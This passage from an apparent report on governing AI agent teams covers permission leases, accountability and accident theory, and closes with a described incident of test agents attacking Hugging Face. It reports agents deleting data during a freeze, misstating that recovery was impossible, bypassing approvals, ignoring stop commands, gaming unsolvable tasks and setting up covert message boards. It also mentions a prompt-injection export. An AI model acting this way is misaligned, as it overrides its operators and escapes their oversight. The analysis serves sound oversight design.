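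Extra links among agents also add coordination overhead. In the scaling study, this overhead was 285% for teams with an orchestrator and 515% for a mixed structure, which did not perform significantly better. Performance levelled off at about 0.4 messages per turn. This fits Dodds and colleagues' finding that the first few cross-links bring most of the benefit, although their model measured congestion rather than the quality of the work.

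### Should agents choose their own roles?

The structures described so far were designed in advance. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested how much of that design agents could do themselves, using about 25,000 task runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The table shows the scores of eight-agent teams running on GPT-4.1-mini, on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Method | How the agents organise themselves | Score |
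|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, read all finished work and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce what they intend to do, then all decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, using only records of earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Agents did best with the sequential method, in which they could choose their roles but not their order. They did worst with near-total autonomy, because they couldn't see what the others were doing and duplicated one another's work. The sequential method also beat the coordinator by 12% to 14% in teams of 16 agents with each of three stronger models.

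This method is much more robust than the sequence of seven members described earlier, in which each member hears only from the one before. The last of the 16 agents can read what all 15 others produced, so if one contributes nothing, the last agent still receives the rest of the work. The drawback is speed, because the agents work one at a time.

Dochkina concludes that models below a certain level of ability need a rigid structure. In a separate test without the fixed order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with free choice of roles than with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. But GLM-5 did 12% better with the sequential method than with a coordinator, so a fixed order may give it enough structure.

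Dochkina also removed agents, including the "hub", from teams of 32 and found that quality recovered within one round. But every agent in these teams was connected to every other, so losing the hub was nothing like losing a department head. The tasks were also artificial, and other AI models graded the answers. Dochkina acknowledges that such models may give higher scores to longer answers.

Xian and colleagues take the opposing view that engineers should build on organisation theory's findings about human firms. They argue that, besides improving results, structure controls who gets which tasks, information and resources. In a medical system, for example, giving each agent a fixed step in a standard workflow makes decisions follow a predictable path, so errors are easier to trace and rules are easier to enforce. Dochkina's scores don't measure these other effects of structure.

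Xian and colleagues don't want to copy human firms wholesale, though. They point out that agents don't consistently keep to an assigned role over a long exchange, so a job title constrains an agent less than it does an employee. They offer no experiment in which human principles beat self-organisation, but they propose that an organisational principle is worth having if it improves average performance over a baseline on a given set of tasks. Dochkina's fixed order meets that standard against the alternatives she tried, so it is an organisational principle too.

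Their main disagreement is about fixed roles. Dochkina considers them a human limitation that agents don't share, and in her experiments eight agents invented 5,006 different roles. Inventing roles may be fine for writing a plan, but a refund department attaches permissions to roles. If an agent is a fraud checker at 10:00 and a payer at 10:05, either somebody has to change its access for every task, or it has both kinds of access all the time and can approve and pay the same false claim.

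The retailer could keep fixed roles in the tree for agents that move money, and have those investigating why kettles melt work in Dochkina's sequence, each reading all the earlier findings. The team leader should then receive the customers' photographs as well as the final report, in case an agent has failed to mention the melted bases.

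## Who can authorise, stop and answer for an agent

An agent that investigates melted kettles in the morning and pays refunds in the afternoon needs different permissions for the two jobs. At the online retailer, what it can do depends on three things that people easily confuse:

- what a manager allowed, such as refunds of up to $100 without approval
- what the software permits, which is whatever limit somebody set in the payment system
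- what the agent's instructions contain, such as a sentence about the $100 limit

Different people set these at different times, so they can drift apart.

| Mismatch | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software permits more than the manager allowed | The payment system accepts refunds of up to $1,000 from the agent | Only the instructions hold the agent back |
| The software permits less | A $50 cap remains from a trial | Valid refunds fail, and staff look for a way round the cap |
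| The instructions are out of date | The department head lowers the limit to $60, but nobody edits the text | The agent keeps paying up to $100 |

The first mismatch is the most dangerous because nothing looks wrong as long as the agent follows its instructions. The other two show up in the accounts as failed or oversized payments.

### From grant to withdrawal

Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes giving agents permissions in the form of leases. For a refund agent, a lease would work as follows:

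1. **Grant.** An agent without a task has almost no access. When a claim arrives, ordinary software (not another agent) issues a lease that names the agent, the task, the data and tools it may use, the decisions it may make, a budget and an expiry time.
2. **Use.** Before an action takes effect, the software checks that the lease is still active and covers the action. It also checks the circumstances, for example that nobody has already paid this refund.
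3. **Expiry.** The lease ends when the agent finishes the task, runs out of time, exceeds the budget or stops sending a regular signal that it is working.
4. **Withdrawal.** Someone with the right to stop the agent can end the lease early. A rule set in advance determines whether a payment already under way finishes or is cancelled.

An agent can pass part of its lease to helper agents, but never more than it holds.

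Leases apply the principle of least privilege, under which an account has only the access its current job requires. If the agent needs five minutes for a claim, a customer who makes one claim a year has her record open to it for five minutes that year instead of all year. This limits the damage if the agent misreads something or an attacker tricks it. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) describes an agent that reconciled data for an unnamed financial firm until an attacker's text led it to export 45,000 customer records. Collard works for a security company and gives few details, but reconciling accounts seldom requires a bulk export. Without permission for one, the agent could have received the same text without exporting any records.

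Narrow permissions also block legitimate work, as Zhu acknowledges. If the software wrongly refused 1% of the retailer's 10,000 daily claims, the team leader would get 100 requests on top of her usual 200 exceptions. She would soon ask for broader leases, so the retailer should count wrongful refusals as carefully as it counts excess permissions.

Least privilege depends on separate credentials. If the refund agent logs in as the team leader, it inherits her $1,000 limit and the records show its payments as hers. Nobody can then lock the agent out without locking her out too. A shared password also defeats the lease, because the agent can keep using it after the lease has ended. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay written with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quotes a figure of only 28% for organisations that can reliably connect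 an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Suppliers are starting to address this. OpenAI is developing workplace agents with their own credentials, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*

Some actions are too damaging for any single account to authorise. Under two-person approval, the software holds them until two people approve them from separate accounts. Zhu would reserve this for changes that are hard to reverse or affect many people, and would let a fixed automatic test provide one of the two approvals. Agents could make small, reversible changes under a standing policy, while larger reversible ones would need one reviewer. In an emergency, a special account could act at once within preset limits, with a compulsory review afterwards. Agents and approvers also need separate credentials, because an agent that can log in as the team leader can propose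 a refund under its own name and approve it under hers.

### Three agents that exceeded their limits

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with Replit's coding agent. He had written his main constraints in capital letters. According to Huang, who draws on Fortune's reporting, the agent worked well enough for eight days, then deleted the records of 1,206 executives and created 4,000 fake user records. When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly said he couldn't.

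Wang and colleagues quote a message in which the agent described the deletion as "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The message is poor evidence of why the agent did it, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. The freeze was only a written instruction and did not change the agent's access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, which put the limit in the software rather than in the agent's instructions.

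In December 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It decided to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working on, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Wang and colleagues report that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed this rule.

In February 2026, after the Financial Times reported the outage, Amazon blamed user error and denied that AI was the cause. It said its access controls had given the engineer's role broader permissions than intended, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Critics such as Huang object that the engineers had authorised a tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to judge that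 deletion was the right fix. Huang adds that Amazon had set its engineers a target for using the tool only weeks earlier.

Both accounts are probably right about part of the cause. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower access, and an engineer with the same access would probably have looked for a smaller fix. Amazon's account covers the part of the cause that a company can correct quickly. It is weaker as a defence of the agent, because an agent can choose to delete an environment, while an ordinary script does so only if somebody has written that step into it. Access that is safe for an experienced engineer may therefore not be safe for an agent acting in the engineer's name.

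The third case, in early 2026, involved OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Huang reports that the agent's memory system dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite several stop commands from her phone, until she ended the process by hand.

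| | Replit | Kiro | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | A freeze on all changes | Two people sign off changes to live systems | Suggest only, and wait for approval |
| Where it applied | In the instructions | In an approval process that the engineer's access could bypass | In the conversation |
| Who could stop the agent | Lemkin, but he learned of the deletion afterwards | The engineer running it, but no second person had to see the change | Yue, by ending the process |
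| What people could restore | The deleted data, despite the agent's answer | The service, after about 13 hours | Probably some of it, since mail services usually keep deleted messages for a time |

Yue's stop commands failed for much the same reason as her original instruction. Both were messages that the agent had to take in and follow. Ending the process worked because it didn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

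Zhu's design therefore stops agents at three levels by withdrawing their leases. A supervising agent can halt any single task. A reviewer decides whether to shut down a whole group, though a person or an automatic safety trigger can do it if the reviewer fails. Only a person can stop the whole organisation, with one action that blocks new leases and cancels every active one. The stop switch keeps its own short list of current leases, so it still works when the main records are down.

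The retailer could let any clerk halt a single claim and let the team leader halt all refund agents. Stopping should require less authority than restarting, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. For example, an hour's pause would delay about 400 refunds. But a stop switch could not have saved PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. The only way to prevent that loss was to deny the agent the necessary permission in advance.

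### When every step has permission

Suppose a customer claims $900 for a broken oven, and the refund agent makes nine payments of $100. Each payment is within the agent's limit, so the claim never reaches the team leader.

Huang explains such failures by distinguishing three levels. A person authorises a task, such as "settle this claim". The software permits or refuses single operations, such as one payment. The harm appears in the outcome, which neither the person nor the software checks. An approval record could therefore show 47 permitted operations without showing their outcome. Huang notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying at which of these levels it must operate.

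Organisations can't realistically review every combination of steps in advance, because an agent with 20 permitted operations can arrange them in 3.2 million different sequences of five. Setting limits on the result is easier. The retailer could cap the total paid per claim, or have software halt all agents if the number of customer records falls by more than 0.1% in a day. The second rule would catch a mass deletion regardless of the steps that led to it. But such rules cover only the outcomes that somebody thought of, and they also cause false alarms, for example when staff clear out old accounts.

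Other researchers want to specify the intended outcome as well. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate only work whose result can be checked, and would attach a statement of permitted authority to every part of the agent's plan, as Huang describes. Engin and Hand propose tracking whether an agent's combined authority is drifting towards a dangerous level. Huang concludes that someone who can't formally specify the expected outcome has granted a licence rather than delegated a task. That standard would also make much human work a licence, since nobody can formally specify, for example, a fair goodwill gesture. The retailer can still cap what the agents spend on such gestures.

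### Rules on paper and rules in practice

A company can also lose track of who is allowed to decide. *The Authority Resolution Framework*, by the independent researcher Shariff (2026), starts from the observation that the same right to decide exists in several versions: the written procedure, the permission in the software, the meaning of the terms, the effect in the real world and the actual standing of the people involved.

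Suppose the retailer's rules require the department head to approve refunds above $1,000. In practice, her assistant approves them when she is travelling, and the payment system still has last year's threshold of $1,500. Experienced staff know this and work around it. An agent has only the rule it can read or the one the software enforces. Shariff argues that agents remove the human judgement that used to compensate for such gaps, rather than creating the gaps themselves.

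The framework's central measure, the "DNA-Coefficient", is meant to express how far documented authority differs from practised authority. Shariff would estimate it from decision logs, a map of who influences whom and structured interviews. Another audit would examine who controls an agent's goals and permissions, because Shariff expects power to move to those people. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm a score before anyone used it.

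In a simple version of the measure, if the department head was supposed to decide 200 large refunds last month and the assistant decided 80 of them, practice departed from the rule in 40% of cases. The number doesn't show whether the rule or the practice should change. If the assistant decides well, the retailer should probably put the delegation in writing and give the assistant a separate account. Shariff describes the measure as proposed rather than validated, and had not yet run a planned pilot. The framework also attaches each right to a single object and, as Shariff acknowledges, can't yet represent obligations with several steps, so it could still fail to catch nine payments on one claim.

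When teams of agents form and dissolve with each task, it becomes hard to reconstruct who decided what. In August 2026, Zhu proposed letting the teams, tools and workflow change freely but keeping the records and the division of powers fixed. Agents that do the work can't approve their own output. Reviewers can approve work and change permissions, but see a case only when the software opens it for them. Supervisors can inspect almost everything and halt a task, but they can't decide what should replace it. Software adds every accepted action to a log that no agent can edit.

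Such a log would have helped in the Replit case by showing that the agent had added the fake user records. It would not have restored the deleted records because, as Zhu notes, a log can identify a lost file but can't recreate its contents, so the company needs separate backups. The log would have done less to prevent the Kiro outage. If the agent's lease had been as broad as the engineer's access, the log would have shown a valid permission for every step up to the deletion. Preventing the outage would have depended on the second approval that Zhu requires for major changes.

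Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests on it, but makes no general claim about its performance. Zhu predicts that leases will reduce outdated permissions and limit damage without blocking too much legitimate work. Zhu also predicts that separate reviewers and supervisors will catch more defects in high-stakes work but may use more resources than they save on routine tasks. Neither prediction has been tested on a large scale.

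The retailer could adopt parts of Zhu's proposal with more confidence than Shariff's. Security engineers have long used expiring permissions, separate accounts and logs that nobody can edit, even if the complete design is new. Shariff's coefficient has no similar history of use, though comparing a month of decisions with the written rules would take little effort and might well reveal unexpected differences.

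### Who answers for an error

The company answers to the customer for its agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger who had asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount later, but the airline's policy required him to apply before he travelled. According to Collard, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

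The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, a retailer probably couldn't escape responsibility for its refund agent with the same argument. The tribunal did not decide who inside the airline should have checked the chatbot's answers.

Managers don't agree on that question. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents a survey that the Wharton School's AI research centre ran with the consultancy GBK Collective. The sample was 1,416 US leaders and employees, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Entrepreneur reports how more than 1,000 business leaders answered when asked who is responsible for a serious error by an AI system:

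| Responsible party | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

With these shares, two respondents picked at random would give the same answer only about one time in five. This doesn't show that people within one company disagree, because the respondents work for different companies, and one company may sensibly put its risk team in charge while another chooses the line manager. More worryingly, when the study's co-author Jeremy Korst asked senior leaders who was accountable, they most often said they had never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* (in Vietnamese).

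Two other surveys did ask people about their own workplaces. IT-Online's *AI is changing leadership faster than organisations are adapting* (2026) reports that 37% of 775 leaders surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research group, called ownership of AI-related leadership decisions inconsistent or unclear. Among organisations where AI was highly integrated into daily work, 85% had clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% of those still exploring it. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, in which a third of 2,025 office workers did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

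When responsibility is unclear, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. A team leader who approves 300 refunds an hour is in this position, because her name is on every refund but she has an average of only 12 seconds to check each one.

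Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which participants held a person, even themselves, more responsible for a harmful mistake when the person's partner was an AI than when it was another human. A second paper found that the mere presence of a manual mode makes people blame a human more for an AI's mistake. An override button may therefore shift blame onto a human more than it prevents errors if nobody has time to use it.

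Executives, too, can be blamed for systems they have little control over. CIO Dive reports that companies hold their chief information officers responsible for AI that those officers often can't see at work. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware proposes a fairer rule: the executive who approved an agent's role is responsible for its design, and a reviewer is responsible only for decisions the reviewer is genuinely able to make. Under this rule, whoever gave the team leader 300 approvals an hour is responsible for the bad refunds she let through.

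### What happens when nobody owns the agent

Unclear ownership of an agent makes its errors more damaging, because it takes longer to find someone who may stop it. Entrepreneur retells an example that Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, gave Bloomberg. At a large US retailer, a mistake in an agent's instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours, or about 50 a minute. Walter doesn't explain why it went on for so long, so unclear ownership is only one possible reason. At that rate, if a clerk had seen a complaint after ten minutes and been free to stop the agent, about 500 customers would have received a false message. If she had then spent two hours looking for someone with the authority to stop it, about 6,500 would have.

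Shared responsibility can also mean that nobody reports an error. Suppose a single owner would report a strange price 90% of the time. If four colleagues see it instead, and each has only a 30% chance of reporting it because each expects another to, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 76%.

An experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University offers some support for this. Her team gave 1,261 managers documents with planted errors, described as the work of an AI tool, a human colleague or an AI team member. Across the 813 reliable responses, the label made little difference, according to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026). But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked the AI team member's work 16% less intensively than the AI tool's, and relied more on other people to catch the errors. This result appeared in only one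 subgroup, so it could be due to chance and needs repeating.

Fear of blame probably also leads people to hide errors. A clerk who expects to answer for the agent's mistakes has reason to correct a wrong refund without reporting it. The customer gets the right amount, but nobody fixes the agent, and the retailer records fewer errors even though the agent still makes them at the same rate.

The second error that Walter described shows why somebody has to be in charge of repairing the damage. A marketing employee at a US electronics company used AI to set prices, and a flawed prompt caused one of the company's main devices to be listed at an 85% discount. More than 700 customers ordered within three hours. Correcting the price took one change, but customer service spent weeks dealing with the orders. Somebody had to decide whether to honour them, and that decision rarely belongs to the person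 who wrote the prompt.

The agent that caused the damage shouldn't decide whether repair is possible either. If Lemkin had accepted the Replit agent's answer, he would have given up on data he could still restore. ITPro's second article quotes Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make on ownership: "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The refund agents need more than one named person, because the duties call for different rights and skills.

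| Duty | Who has it | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Grant and renew permissions | Department head | Another department head |
| Stop all refund agents | Team leader | Risk office |
| Restore data and recover money | A named engineer and a named accountant | One colleague for each |
| Tell customers and settle their claims | Head of customer service | Shift manager |
| Approve a restart | Department head, after the repair | Risk office |

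The deputies matter most at night, because the agents still pay refunds then and someone with the authority to stop them has to be awake and know how.

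## How local faults become organisation-wide accidents

The deputy on the retailer's night shift can stop a refund agent that makes an obvious mistake. Stepping in is harder when several small faults combine. Suppose a supplier's data feed lists a $60 kettle at $6, and a pricing agent copies the error. A fraud agent, which flags any claim above the current price, then holds every legitimate $60 refund. The team leader sees what looks like a wave of fraud and tells the agents to be stricter with kettles. Each response makes sense given the information that person or agent has, but together they make the problem worse.

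The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents" in his 1984 book of that name. He called them normal because two features make them inevitable in some systems, however well people run them, not because they are frequent. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that the designers never intended and the operators can't see or quickly understand. This often happens through a component that serves several purposes, like the price list that both the pricing and fraud agents read. The second is tight coupling, which for Perrow also means a fixed order of steps and no easy substitute if one fails.

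Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was losing water.

The two features call for different kinds of control.

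| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post office, assembly line: central or local control can work | Dam, railway: central control |
| **Complex interactions** | University, research firm: local control | Nuclear plant, chemical plant: needs both |

In a tightly coupled system, people have no time to confer, so they must carry out a central plan immediately and without argument. If the system is also complex, the plan often won't fit what is happening, so the people closest to the problem must be free to investigate and improvise. Perrow argued that an organisation can hardly train the same people to do both. He concluded that society should redesign some of these systems and abandon others, including nuclear power.

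Refunds alone are loosely coupled because a claim can wait until tomorrow, but pricing is tightly coupled because its agents react to rivals within seconds. The retailer moves its refunds towards the bottom right of the table when it connects the two departments through one price list.

### The aircraft carrier's answer

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought nearly impossible. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. In 1990 Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies for the label if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

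An aircraft carrier has strict ranks, and on a quiet day orders come down through them. When aircraft are landing in quick succession, authority moves to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, even if that person is junior. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has the right and the duty to suspend flight operations if they see a danger. When the pace slows, orders come down through the ranks again. For emergencies, the crew has a third arrangement with rehearsed roles.

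This takes constant training, partly because sailors keep leaving and new ones arrive. It also takes slack, such as overlapping duties and several people watching each landing. The crew needs a shared understanding of what is going on, which it maintains through constant radio talk. People also have to report their own errors. A seaman on the USS Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases ashore until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman's commander praised him at a formal ceremony.

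In 1987 the psychologist Karl Weick proposed that aircraft carriers escape Perrow's dilemma by centralising assumptions and priorities, through training and shared stories, and then leaving decisions to the sailors. Sailors who share these priorities can improvise separately without working against each other. With Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, Weick later listed the habits that support this: attention to small failures, reluctance to settle for simple explanations, awareness of current operations, readiness to recover and deference to expertise.

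If the retailer deferred to expertise when the tempo rises, it would hand authority to its agents, because an agent often has the most information then. But that is also when its people are least able to check the agents. A safer version could follow the carrier's practice, in which any sailor may stop a landing but a junior sailor can't order an aircraft to take off. The retailer could likewise let any agent or clerk halt a suspicious action but allow only a few people to approve one.

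### Sagan's and Leveson's objections

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses, although no weapon had ever exploded by accident, a record that seemed to favour the Berkeley group. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal to launch nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

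The alarm was itself a safety device, and Sagan argued that backups can reduce safety in three ways. They add interactions that nobody foresaw, they let people assume that someone else is checking, and they encourage managers to run the system faster. He also doubted that organisations learn from errors as well as the carrier studies suggest, because people hide mistakes that could hurt their careers or budgets.

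La Porte replied that his group had never claimed its organisations were accident-proof, or that copying their habits would guarantee safety. It had described how some organisations perform far better than theory predicted. Perrow's claim is hard to refute, because an accident remains possible however long a system has run safely. The Wisconsin case fits both views, because a safety system nearly caused a disaster and a man on the spot used his judgement to prevent it.

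In 2009 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and three colleagues criticised both schools for confusing reliability with safety. A system can be dangerous even when every component does exactly what its designers specified, as with the half-price kettles that customers returned at full price. They also argued that the Berkeley group hadn't really answered Perrow, because air traffic controllers, for example, loosen the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart. But they considered Perrow too pessimistic about what engineers can design out. In their approach, designers identify the constraints that keep a system safe and make sure that every level enforces them.

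Part of this disagreement is about the word "reliability", which the Berkeley researchers used to mean a whole organisation's reliability in avoiding catastrophe, not that of its components. Leveson's approach depends on somebody knowing which constraints matter, and the most worrying accidents Perrow describes come from interactions that nobody has anticipated. Still, her approach gives the retailer something definite to do about the interactions it has anticipated.

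### What one controller can handle

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) shows mathematically how the number of available responses limits control. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose 12 kinds of disturbance can hit the refund department and the team leader has three possible responses. Suppose also that using the same response for two different disturbances always leads to two different results. Each response can then produce a given result for at most one disturbance, so her three responses can produce it for at most three. The 12 disturbances therefore lead to at least four different results (12 ÷ 3). To get the same result every time, she needs 12 responses.

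The proof is sound, but its condition often doesn't hold. Halting the department gives the same result for nearly every disturbance, because no refunds go out. The law shows that precise control requires many different responses, but a crude halt may need only one, although it also stops the department's work. The law therefore doesn't prove that a manager must be as complex as the agents she supervises.

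Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist who studies complex systems, applied similar reasoning to organisations. In a pure hierarchy, two departments can coordinate only through the head they share, so their coordinated behaviour can't be more complex than the head can handle. If the head can pass on 100 yes-or-no decisions an hour, the refund and pricing departments can't coordinate more than 100 such choices an hour. At one decision per product, 50,000 products would take 500 hours.

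This follows from information theory if the head is the only connection, but in practice she seldom is. One rule set in advance, such as "never repay more than the customer paid", coordinates both departments on all 50,000 products if both can look up the order. Copies of one model may also act alike without exchanging messages, because they have the same training. Tasks that don't affect each other need no coordination. Bar-Yam's broader claim that growing complexity pushes hierarchies to become networks is plausible, but he has not proved it for real organisations. Extra links, such as those in multiscale networks, reduce the load on the head, but they also allow agents to coordinate without her knowledge.

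### How 1,200 separate agents became one group

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

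The incident began with a local fault, a set of tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Many agents that made no progress looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

The agents communicated through an internal store from which they all fetched software. The store didn't hide one user's activity from another, so agents could leave each other notes there. They had already done this in training in May, using a login that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any vulnerability. This is the kind of case Leveson had in mind, because no component had to fail for the agents to break the constraint that they stay separate. The store also fits Perrow's description of a component with several purposes, since it supplied software, carried messages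 and later gave agents a way onto the internet.

After that, the agents were very tightly coupled. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on the main message board in its first three hours. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 600 an hour. When agents confirmed a first way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined.

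Sharing information on the board did not make it more accurate, and hundreds of agents shared the same mistake. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the scoring program would check how they obtained each answer. OpenAI had not built that check, and the agents could already produce answers that would have passed. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

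### What staff knew, and when

METR's assignment didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of what staff knew comes mainly from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used the shared store to reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and some of the internet access |
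| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test run was not required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline |
| 6–7 July | – | Staff rebuilt the store, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests |
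| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | Not detected |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Not detected |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to the connection with Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped the tests |

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The warning was lost on its way up the hierarchy, as the warning about the melted kettles was at the retailer.

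The repairs of 6 July fixed the software weaknesses but not the agents' behaviour, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Wiping the store erased the old messages, but some of the new agents came from a model that had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI believes this training rewarded improvised communication and probably made the idea more obvious to those agents.

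CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware. OpenAI's own dates support a narrower charge, that staff knew by 5 July that someone or something had seized administrator control of a shared service during these tests, and that the company restarted them two days later. The dates don't show that anyone expected an attack on another company.

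Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The company says that some could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That is a fair defence for the notes in May, which must have just seemed odd, but a much weaker one for July, because a confirmed break-in is a serious warning even without hindsight.

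The two companies also took time to combine their evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public a day later.

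### Who could step in

Nobody at OpenAI intervened in the attack, because nobody there had noticed it. It slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

On 27 June, the on-call staff could have stopped the test run but left it going. OpenAI has since reversed that default and now expects staff to pause an activity if a monitor raises a severe alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. It plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that this authority was not clear enough before.

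Pausing by default reduces the time available for testing. If a company has three alerts a week that it can't clear in time, and each takes six hours to investigate, it loses 18 hours of testing a week. Staff under pressure to finish may then become quicker to dismiss alerts as false. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But that estimate concerns an incident OpenAI already understood, so it shows little about how well the monitor would detect a new kind of failure or how many false alarms it would raise.

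Even after OpenAI decided to stop, it needed time to find everything that was running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the internal models involved, but they later found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July.

### Did the agents behave like a carrier crew?

The agents organised themselves in some ways, naming owners for shared files and developing signals for "hold" and "veto". When a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate for taking over. But another agent gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then treated their silence as consent.

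| What a carrier crew needs | What the incident showed | Can agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits, and they did so more often as one training run went on | They learn skills well, but can learn bad habits just as well |
| Slack | Many agents were available, but most of those on the board turned to the same project | In numbers, yes. In independent judgement, not reliably |
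| Shared understanding | Discoveries spread within hours, and so did the false belief about scoring | They share information fast, but don't always check it |
| Error reporting | Agents apologised to each other for false alarms | Among themselves, yes. To people, this is unproven |

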